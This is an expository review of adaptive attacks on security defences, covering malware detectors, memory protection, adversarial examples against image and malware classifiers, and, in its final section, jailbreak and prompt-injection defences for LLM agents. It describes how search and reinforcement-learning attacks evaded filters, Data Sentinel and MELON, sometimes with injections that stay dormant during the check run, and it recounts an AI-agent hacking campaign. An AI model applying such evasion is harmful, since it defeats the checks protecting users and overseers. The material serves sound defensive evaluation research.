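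Both large collections label an app malicious if at least four antivirus products flag it and harmless if none does. Malware that evades every product is therefore labelled harmless, and a detector that misses it is scored as correct.

A detector that does not learn from old malware might lose accuracy more slowly. *Moirae* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that run an app and judge its behaviour without training on earlier samples. Their accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 per cent on apps from 2017 to 2021, while the accuracy of a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92 to 62 per cent. The agents still missed about 23 per cent of the malware from 2021, partly because some of it did nothing malicious during the test. The AI models behind the agents may also have learned about malware from those years during training.

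### How intruders changed their way in

The history of memory protection is a clearer case of attackers and defenders responding to each other. Hamlet and Lamb (2016), in *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection*, describe how attackers used buffer overflows to inject code until operating systems introduced data execution prevention (DEP), which stops the processor from running code in memory meant for data. Attackers then turned to return-oriented programming, which reuses code already in memory, and operating systems adopted ASLR to make that code harder to find. Hamlet and Lamb consider neither defence particularly effective alone, because an attacker can inject code if there is no DEP and reuse existing code if there is no ASLR. Since most systems now use both, a fall in memory attacks would not show how much ASLR had contributed.

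Attackers can also switch to targets that these defences do not cover. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes yearly figures from the break-ins it investigates. SecurityWeek reports that email phishing was the way in for 22 per cent of them in 2022 and 6 per cent in 2025. Attackers had also adopted Beacon, a remote-control program from the Cobalt Strike testing kit. It appeared in more than a quarter of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 and 2 per cent in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes spies who target routers and other network devices because these usually lack the monitoring software found on ordinary computers.

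The three vulnerabilities intruders used most often to gain access in 2025 were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle's E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint. None of them requires the attacker to corrupt memory, so ASLR offers no protection against them. Memory defences may have pushed attackers towards such flaws, but companies also run a lot of business software reachable from the internet, and one year's list cannot show a shift.

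Mandiant sells security services, so it benefits when threats appear serious. Its figures also cover only intrusions that someone discovered. In 34 per cent of the 2025 cases, the victim learned of the break-in from an outside organisation. The median time an intruder went undetected fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 in 2025, but it could also fall if the most skilful intruders became better at hiding, because those never discovered are not counted.

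### Attacks that do not pay

Many possible attacks never happen because they would not make money, as Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argued. The calculation in Forrest and colleagues' argument for diversity can be extended to show this. If an attack costs *C* to develop, reaches *n* machines, succeeds on a share *s* of them and earns *v* from each success, it pays only if

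*nsv* > *C*.

Suppose an attack reaches 10,000 machines and succeeds on 1 per cent of them, earning $100 each time. It brings in $10,000, so an attacker will not bother if it costs $20,000 to develop. If better tools reduce the cost to $6,000, the attack becomes profitable. A defence that then halves the success rate to 0.5 per cent makes it unprofitable again, even though the attack still succeeds on 50 machines.

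A defence can therefore work well for years because no one has a reason to adapt to it. Suppose getting around a new defence costs $5,000 and earns an average of $1 for each machine that uses the defence. Attackers will ignore it until more than 5,000 machines use it. A good record on a few hundred machines is therefore poor evidence of how the defence would perform if everyone adopted it. Spies and other attackers who are not after money may adapt long before it is worthwhile for criminals.

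Figures on vulnerabilities are consistent with the economic argument. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that investigators at Google have seen attackers exploit only 0.23 per cent of the vulnerabilities disclosed between January and August 2026. Attackers may be exploiting some of the others undetected, and they have had little time to exploit the newest ones.

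### Why ASLR spread and other moving defences did not

Hamlet and Lamb of Sandia National Laboratories observed in 2016 that more than ten years of research on moving-target defence had produced few widely adopted techniques other than ASLR, which was already in Windows, Linux, Android and Apple's systems. They suspected that many of the other techniques interfered with things users and administrators depend on, and that small laboratory experiments had not revealed the problem.

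They proposed to check for such conflicts by drawing a graph of the steps that users, administrators and attackers each have to take. Every step has a cost *d*, up to a maximum of *m*. The cost of a whole path is

*c* = *m*[1 − Π(1 − *d*/*m*)],

where Π means multiplying the terms for all the steps. With a maximum of 10, one step that costs 5 gives a total of 5, and two such steps give 7.5. A good defence makes the attacker's cheapest path expensive and leaves everyone else's nearly unchanged.

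ASLR hinders attackers more than users because attackers need to know memory addresses in advance and users do not. Hamlet and Lamb estimated that it takes up less than 1 per cent of users' processor time. An unexpected change of IP address, by contrast, interrupts legitimate connections as well as attacks.

This explanation is plausible, but Hamlet and Lamb did not ask administrators why they had rejected other defences. They chose the costs themselves and worked through a case they already knew was a success. The method might not have identified the failures in advance.

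Ten years later, ASLR is still the main example. The memory tagging that Apple introduced on its phones in 2025 also relies on small secret values that users never have to deal with. There is little public evidence that companies routinely rotated platforms or shuffled network addresses in 2025 or 2026, although some may do so without disclosing it.

### The time between disclosure and exploitation

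Mandiant and its colleagues at Google estimate that the average time to exploit a vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and −7 in 2025. They count from the patch's release, so a negative number means exploitation began before it. Some news reports have misstated this as exploitation "under seven days" after disclosure.

A single very early exploit can produce an average of −7 days even when attackers usually strike after the patch. For example, if they exploit nine flaws three days after the patches and a tenth 97 days before its patch, the average is −7. The average also leaves out the great majority of vulnerabilities, which no one is known to have exploited, so it is a poor estimate of how long a typical flaw remains safe.

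Counts of exploited flaws have also risen. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, confirmed the exploitation of 146 newly disclosed high-severity vulnerabilities in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) has more recent figures, which Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) summarises:

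| Monthly average | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days (exploited before a patch exists) | 8 | 11 |
| Other exploited vulnerabilities | 2.5 | 7 |

The last row is the difference between the first two. Exploitation of flaws that already had a patch or public description nearly tripled, while zero-day exploitation rose by less than half. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and public descriptions and write exploits from them, but the counts alone cannot confirm this. Monthly disclosures of new vulnerabilities also more than doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740, which gave attackers more to choose from.

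Some of the increase in disclosures comes from defenders who use AI to look for flaws. For example, an AI research agent found a command-injection flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within a week. Google's researchers call such cases an early indicator rather than an established trend. They also note that cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws in their own services without publishing them, so public records understate the benefit to defenders.

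*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck likewise found that attackers had exploited only 1 per cent of AI-discovered vulnerabilities. A VulnCheck researcher said that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. The 1 per cent is higher than Google's 0.23 per cent for all vulnerabilities, but the companies may count differently, and researchers tend to use AI tools on important software that attackers also target.

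AI can also shorten the period before disclosure. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw after he learned only roughly what it concerned. Open-source projects often tell a small group about a flaw while they prepare a fix, which becomes riskier if a rumour gives outsiders enough information to find the flaw. In October 2026, attackers tried to exploit serious flaws in PHP, a language used by about 70 per cent of websites, before a patch was available. *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* (The Costa Rica News, 2026) puts the first attempt four days before the patch, while *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) puts it 12 hours before.

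The median time organisations took to finish patching rose from 32 to 43 days, according to figures from a 2026 data breach report cited by The Costa Rica News. If attackers have an exploit four days after a patch comes out, an organisation that takes 43 days to install it is exposed for 39 days. A defence that doesn't require knowledge of the flaw is valuable during that time, but only if the exploit depends on something the defence changes.

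Ezra and Zhang, writing for an investment firm, describe a campaign that shows how address changes might help. On 31 August 2026, one person used several hundred AI agents to attack a print-management server through two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The agents built a test laboratory, wrote the exploits and broke into the first victim in less than four hours. When the main campaign began the next morning, they compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries.

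The agents had taken their list of targets from an internet scanning service, so changing the servers' addresses after the scan would have made much of the list useless, as it would for a hit-list worm. But the agents could have requested a new list.

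## Adaptive attacks on image and malware classifiers

The Android malware detectors lost accuracy over the years even though nobody was trying to evade them specifically. To study deliberate evasion, researchers make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier misclassifies them. Most of this work has been on images.

### Small changes that alter the answer

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. Researchers limit how much the attacker may change the image. A common limit, *ε* = 8/255, lets each number change by at most about 0.031, a change people can hardly see. Other limits cap the total distance from the original or the number of pixels changed.

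Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right whatever change the attacker makes within a set limit. Researchers can't try every change, so they run an attack and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. A weak attack misses changes that would have worked, so the resulting estimate of robust accuracy is too high.

The usual attack follows a gradient. A loss function *L*(*x*, *y*) measures how wrong the classifier's output is for an image *x* whose true label is *y*. The gradient of the loss, ∇*L*, shows how it would respond to a small change in each number. An attacker with white-box access, who can see the model's internals, calculates the gradient and repeatedly updates the image:

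*x* ← Proj[*x* + *α* sign(∇*L*(*x*, *y*))],

where *α* is the step size and Proj brings the image back within the limit. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

Small changes add up because an image contains so many numbers. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every number by 0.031 in the most harmful direction shifts the score by 0.95, whereas choosing each direction at random typically shifts it by about 0.02.

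Malware writers have less freedom than image attackers because the altered program must still work. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) describes detectors that record whether a program has each of many features, such as a call to a particular system function. Because each feature is either present or absent, attackers can't change it slightly, as they could a pixel, but they can add features from harmless programs.

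### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

By 2017 researchers had mostly failed to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, and several teams were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They considered an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how it worked but had no access to the trained version.

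Six of the ten methods did much worse than their developers had believed, even when the attacker did not know the methods were in use, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, which examined the classifier's inner layers, caught 99 per cent of examples from two simple attacks. The best version the two researchers could train caught 81 per cent of examples from the stronger attack and wrongly flagged 28 per cent of normal images.

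Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker with full knowledge of the detector could evade all ten detection methods they tested. For each method, they designed a loss function to find images that both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. Against these attacks, five of the methods added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One detector relied on a quirk of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The pixels around the border of these images are almost always zero, but the usual attacks changed them slightly. An attacker who knows this can leave those pixels unchanged. The detector found no such difference in CIFAR-10.

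Carlini and Wagner recommended that developers test their defences against strong attacks, show that an attacker who knows the defence still fails, report false alarms, test on more than MNIST, and publish their code. Seven of the ten methods had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those before testing them.

### Defences that hid the gradient

A defence can stop a gradient attack without making the classifier any harder to fool. This is called gradient masking: the input changes that fool the classifier still exist, but the gradient no longer leads to them.

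In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each number in an image with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The developers had designed an attack for this encoding and reported 50 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at *ε* = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced robust accuracy to zero by using the real encoding to calculate the classifier's answer and a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient.

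They also listed signs of gradient masking that a tester can check for:

- A one-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- An attacker who cannot see the model does better than one who can.
- Random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails.
- An attack fails on some images even with no limit on the changes.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. It looks for model settings *θ* that solve

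min_*θ* E[max_*δ* *L_θ*(*x* + *δ*, *y*)],

where *δ* is any change within the limit and E is the average over the training data. In other words, it minimises the loss under the worst change that the training attack can find. The better of the two had 47 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at *ε* = 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its developers' claims.

How well adversarial training works depends on the attack used in training. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80 per cent under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30 per cent, less than adversarial training achieved alone, because the model had been trained against an attack that was too weak.

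### Thirteen defences whose developers had tried to adapt

Researchers soon began to test their own defences more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then selected thirteen recent defences that illustrated different ideas, and got around every one. These are six of their results on CIFAR-10:

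| Defence | How it works | *ε* | Robust accuracy reported | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | 8/255 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines models trained on different yes-or-no tasks | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several models to differ | 0.01 | 48% | 0% |
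| Mixup inference | Blends the input with random images | 8/255 | About 57% | 44% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and fills them in | 8/255 | About 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses a separate detector for each class | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

The robust accuracy measured for the ensemble-diversity defence depended heavily on the effort put into the attack. The developers had run PGD for only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, robust accuracy fell from 48 to 26 per cent. It fell to 20 per cent with 50 steps, 10 per cent with 250 steps and 7 per cent when they repeated the attack three times. A different type of attack reduced it to 5 per cent, and to zero when repeated. All these attacks used existing techniques.

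Other developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, but had not checked whether it suited their own. Some defences also failed to make the underlying model more robust. The model used with Mixup inference had 42.5 per cent robust accuracy without it, about the same as with it. ME-Net's robust accuracy was 32 per cent, lower than the 40 per cent or more that adversarial training achieved alone.

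Tramèr and colleagues did not choose the thirteen defences at random, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail. Some of the thirteen kept part of their robust accuracy. The study's clearest finding is that the developers' own adaptive tests were unreliable. The developers of twelve of the defences replied, and all of them confirmed that the attacks worked.

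### AutoAttack as a minimum test

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard robustness test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, one that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and one that needs only the classifier's outputs. The classifier counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

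Combining attacks helps when they succeed on different images. Suppose that, out of 100 images, one attack succeeds on images 1 to 40 and another on images 31 to 70. Robust accuracy is 60 per cent against either attack alone, but 30 per cent against the two combined.

AutoAttack made defences easier to compare. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to score them and listed more than 120 models by the time *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* appeared in 2022.

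Unlike a static attack set, AutoAttack calculates new changes for every model, but it always searches for them in the same way. Croce and Hein tested it on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also can't be used directly on defences that detect and reject inputs. Tramèr and colleagues add that, for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A defence that does well against AutoAttack therefore still needs testing with an attack designed for it, although a poor result is enough to reject a claim of robustness.

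### Attacking the average of a random defence

Randomness makes a defence look stronger in tests than it is because the gradient changes with each random draw. A step that harms the classifier under one draw may help it under the next, so the attack makes little progress.

An attacker can instead maximise the average loss over the defence's random choices *r*,

E_*r*[*L*(*f_r*(*x*), *y*)],

where *f_r* is the classifier under draw *r*. The gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by drawing *r* several times at each step. Suppose two draws are equally likely. One change to the image raises the loss by 3 under the first draw and lowers it by 2 under the second, for an average gain of 0.5. Another raises it by 1 under both. An attacker who sees only the first draw will pick the first change, although the second is better on average.

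One of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke enlarged each image to a random size and placed it at a random position in a frame, giving 12,528 combinations, or at most 13.6 bits of entropy. Its developers tested it with an attack on a small fixed set of combinations, which left accuracy at 32.8 per cent, and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over newly drawn combinations at each step of their attack and reduced accuracy to zero. Entropy is a poor measure of such a defence because one altered image worked for nearly all the combinations, so the attacker never had to guess which one was in use.

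Randomness had some effect in Carlini and Wagner's tests. One detector randomly switched off parts of the network, classified the image 30 times and flagged it if the answers varied too much. Their first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60 per cent of the examples. When they averaged the loss over many versions of the network, the attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images had to be about five times as large as without the defence, but people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the most promising of the ten methods.

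### Trying again

Attackers can also exploit randomness by repeating an attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.05, the chance that at least one of *k* = 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. A tester who tries each input once would report that the defence stops 95 per cent of attacks. If the classifier were not random, the same figure would mean that attacks work on 5 per cent of inputs, and resubmitting any of the others would not change the result.

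Tramèr and colleagues found a defence whose outputs were so variable that it misclassified ordinary test images 5 to 10 per cent of the time. An attacker could submit the same unaltered image repeatedly until the defence made a mistake. Averaging over more random samples for each answer would fix this, but would make every classification slower.

Test results for random defences therefore depend on what counts as a success. In some tests, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. This rule makes their results more convincing, but it understates the danger from an attacker who can retry. An altered image that works 80 per cent of the time would pass the test only about 11 per cent of the time, but it would almost certainly work at least once in ten attempts.

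The retry formula assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker and that every attempt gets a new random draw. But an antivirus company that catches a malware file once may block it everywhere. A defender can also derive the random draw from the input, so that the same file always gets the same answer. The attacker would then have to change the file before each new attempt without stopping the malware from working.

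### Classifiers that rotate or replace their models

Moving-target classifiers apply randomness to whole models. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) gives the usual argument for them, that a model which never changes is an easy target for repeated attacks, even after adversarial training. The designs differ in when they change:

- MTDeep picks one of several trained networks at random for each image, using probabilities calculated from a Stackelberg game.
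- Morphence keeps a pool of models made from one base model and replaces the pool after a set number of queries. Its developers aimed to keep its accuracy on normal images close to the base model's and to make the models in the pool differ.
- StratDef, designed for malware detection, first selects a varied set of models and then chooses between them strategically for each prediction. *StratDef* (2022) presents this as a way to handle unfamiliar attacks, which adversarial training alone may not stop.

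The main threat to all of them is transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. Models trained for the same task tend to rely on similar patterns in the data, so they share weaknesses. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one using only the other, succeeding 98 per cent of the time. The changes had to be about two and a half times as large as in a direct attack, so using a different model made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

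Attacks transfer between models less reliably when the limit on changes to the input is tight. Tramèr and colleagues note that networks with the same design can differ greatly internally if their training starts from different random values, and that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A rotating defence could therefore do well against a careless transfer attack and still fail against a direct one.

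If a defence picks among models at random, an attacker who knows them all can attack them together by averaging the loss over them. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) made a similar criticism of an earlier design, which chose among three to six models known to the attacker, so one image might fool them all. The paper proposed that each device generate its own models, which the attacker would not have, and use them together to detect attacks as well.

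Even an example that fools only one of three models may be enough. If the defence picks a model at random for each query, five attempts give the attacker an 87 per cent chance of success. Rotating models works best when they share few weaknesses and the attacker can't retry.

Rashid and Such, who had also developed StratDef, tested several moving-target defences on Android and Windows malware data. In their transfer attack, the attacker:

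1. Trains a varied set of substitute models, either on the defence's training data or on its answers to queries.
2. Alters a malware sample until it fools one substitute.
3. Reverses any change that would break the program.
4. Checks the sample against the other substitutes, and submits it only if it fools enough of them, such as 75 per cent.

The fourth step adapts the attack to a moving target. An example that fools most of the substitute models is more likely to work whichever model the defence is using. Rashid and Such report high levels of evasion, and their new strategies improved evasion rates by up to 50 per cent over earlier ones.

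An attacker who could only query the defence needed no more than 100 samples to train effective substitutes, so a defence that replaces its models after many queries may act too late. An attacker who has the training data needs no queries to build substitutes and would not trigger the replacement. Replacement models also help little if they learn the same weaknesses from similar data. In that case, the old models still carry information about the new ones, so the defence fails Hobson and colleagues' timeliness condition.

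Rashid and Such's attackers did not know at first that the target was moving. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, they would be assumed to know this and more, so the tests probably understate the danger in that respect. Rashid and Such also showed that attackers could work out how some of the defences produced their predictions and recover some important settings. But Rashid and Such checked whether the malware would still work only by looking at its list of features, and building a real program with those features could be harder.

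### Randomness that supports a proof

Randomised smoothing uses noise to prove that no small change to the input can alter the classifier's answer. It makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ* to every number in each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common answer.

Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and suppose *p* is above one half. If an attacker moves the input by a total distance *d*, the probability of that answer is still at least

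Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The bound holds because the noise around the original input overlaps with the noise around the altered one. The answer cannot change while this probability stays above one half, which is guaranteed if

*d* < *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*).

With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the guarantee covers any change up to a distance of 0.32, even if the attacker knows the model and the distribution of the noise. The answer is a majority vote over many samples, so retrying helps the attacker little if *p* is well above one half.

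The main limit is the size of the guaranteed distance. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a total distance of 1.74. With *σ* = 0.25, a guarantee covering that distance would require all but about two in a trillion noisy copies to get the same answer. Sampling can't confirm such a high probability. Even if 100,000 samples all agreed, the guaranteed distance would be only about 0.95, with 99.9 per cent confidence. More noise extends the guarantee if *p* stays the same, but it also makes images harder to classify.

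The proof also covers only changes measured by total distance. A slight rotation may move an image much further than the proof covers while leaving it easy to recognise. Gaussian noise doesn't suit a malware detector's yes-or-no features, which need a different kind of noise and a different bound.

### Evaluation methods in 2026

RobustBench and AutoAttack were still standard in 2026, but Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, criticised scoring models at a single value of *ε*. If one model has 60 per cent robust accuracy at *ε* = 4/255 and 30 per cent at 8/255, while another has 55 and 35 per cent, the first ranks higher at 4/255 and the second at 8/255. When Scionis and colleagues varied the limit on total distance, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the rankings.

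They proposed measuring robust accuracy over a range of limits. Their method searches for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, and chooses a combination of attacks to fit the tester's query budget. They compared it with AutoAttack on 13 defences that they had not used to choose the attacks. When the limit was on total distance, their method matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. When the limit was on the largest change to any one number, it matched or beat AutoAttack on 10.

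The method also estimates how far a chosen combination falls short of running every attack in the collection. A new kind of attack might do better than all of them, so testers still have reason to design attacks for each defence.

Although tests have improved, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no existing defence satisfactorily combines practical robustness, proof and the ability to work at scale. It reports that adversarial training still holds up in adaptive tests, but works poorly for large models, lowers accuracy on normal inputs and gives little protection against kinds of change not used in training.

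## Adaptive attacks on the defences of large language models

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests and often give them standing instructions in a hidden system prompt. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to give help its developer has forbidden. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. Attackers often hide injections in material the model reads, such as emails or web pages. Injections can do the most harm when the model is an agent, which can use tools to send messages, change files or carry out other tasks.

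An attack on an image classifier usually stays within a limit such as *ε* and follows a gradient. An attacker who writes text has no such limit, but changing one word can alter the model's answer unpredictably, so gradients are a poor guide. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient attack on language models, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce a 20-token suffix. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observed that skilled people routinely do better by trial and error. They also criticised developers for testing defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defence. They considered this worse than the testing of image classifiers a decade earlier.

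### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences of four types:

- Prompting defences add instructions. Spotlighting uses markers to help the model tell instructions from outside material, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material, and RPO adds text optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) use examples of attacks to teach the model to resist them.
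- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) are separate classifiers that block suspicious text.
- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check that an injection should fail.

Each attack repeatedly proposes some text, scores the result and uses the most promising attempts to produce new ones. The researchers used the gradient attack, GCG, only on RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model made five attempts per session, received the response and score after each one, and learned from the attempts that scored well. It had 32 sessions for each case and was given a description of how the defence works. The search attack was an evolutionary algorithm in which one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another rated the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries. The human attacks came from an online competition with more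 than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

At least one of these attacks succeeded in about 90 per cent or more of cases against ten of the twelve defences, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2 per cent success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel and banking tasks for agents, but the search attack succeeded in 96 per cent of cases. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and 98 per cent of the time against RPO. A case counts as a success if any attempt works, so these rates are not the share of the attacker's messages that got through.

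The table gives results on AgentDojo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The median number of queries leaves out cases in which the search failed:

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
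| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The attacker needed about one extra query to get past each of the two prompting defences. PIGuard was the hardest to get past, but it almost halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

On another model, GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded even with no defence, while the search succeeded 75 per cent of the time. A developer who tested a new defence on that model with the fixed attack would have seen a perfect score even if the defence did nothing. GPT-5 Mini also resisted the search better than the other models did, and with Spotlighting the search succeeded in only 47 per cent of cases. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget to overcome this resistance, but they did not try one.

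### People and programs as attackers

The search and the human competitors both attacked 29 combinations of task, defence and model. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them, and the competitors, taken together, succeeded in all of them. This compares a single run of the search with the attempts of as many as several hundred people. Repeating the search would probably have raised its success rate. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

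The result is very different when measured per submission. In the competition's MELON challenge, at most 2.4 per cent of submissions succeeded on each of the six models, though this count also required the agent to finish the user's own task. Without MELON, only 1.9 to 11.1 per cent succeeded on the same task, depending on the model, so most of the failures cannot be credited to the defence. On one model, the rate was slightly higher with MELON than without it.

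Success rates per submission are also a poor way to compare defences. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded with no defence and 23.8 per cent with PromptGuard. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how much they had practised. The organisers did not tell competitors which defences they faced, and competitors who knew might have needed fewer attempts.

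### Defences that keep a secret

Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably changed the model's behaviour, so the system rejects it. Its developers used a form of adversarial training to make the detector more sensitive to injections.

The reinforcement-learning attack got past Data Sentinel with text that redefined the user's task instead of cancelling it. The detector still repeated the key, and the main model did the attacker's task about as accurately as with no defence. The defended system supplied the secret itself, as in a deputy attack on address randomisation, so a longer key or one that changed more often would not have helped.

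MELON runs an agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the same outside material. If both runs make the same tool call, such as sending a particular email, the material probably caused the call, and MELON raises an alarm. A prompt injection escapes notice only if it works in the first run and does nothing in the second, which should be difficult for an attacker who doesn't know about the second run.

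With Llama-3.3-70B as the underlying model, the search succeeded in 76 per cent of cases without any information about MELON, because it found by chance injections that worked only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search MELON's paper and code, it quickly found ways to make the injection depend on the task the agent was doing, and it succeeded in 95 per cent of cases. Without MELON the search succeeded every time, so the defence lowered the success rate by 24 percentage points when the attacker didn't know its design and by 5 when the attacker did. Varying the replacement request at random might not help much, since an injection that acts only during the user's real task can stay inactive under any replacement.

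### Randomly assembled prompts

In *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) turned the prompt into a moving target. Applications often put fixed markers, called separators, around the user's text to distinguish it from the developer's instructions. An attacker who knows the closing separator can include a copy of it in the input, so that the text after it appears to come from the developer. Their method, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, picks a new pair of separators at random for each request, so a separator that an attacker learns from one request is usually out of date by the next. Picking the pair takes only 0.06 milliseconds.

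If there are *n* equally likely pairs and a correct guess always works, the attack succeeds with probability

*P* = 1/*n* + [(*n* − 1)/*n*]*q*,

where *q* is the average chance of success after a wrong guess. With 100 pairs and *q* = 5 per cent, *P* is 5.95 per cent. Using a million pairs would reduce it only to about 5 per cent. If an attacker finds an approach that works 90 per cent of the time whatever the separators, *P* will be at least 90 per cent however many pairs there are. The random choice protects only against attacks that depend on the separators, and *q* measures everything else.

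Wang and colleagues tested the defence with 1,200 fixed attack texts of 12 kinds, which they tried five times each on four models. The defence blocked 98.2 per cent of attempts on GPT-3.5, 98.1 per cent on GPT-4, 95.7 per cent on DeepSeek-V3 and 91.8 per cent on Llama 3.3. The paper's claim to block over 98 per cent "across models" is therefore true only of the two GPT models. Attacks that asked the model to play a role succeeded 33 per cent of the time on Llama.

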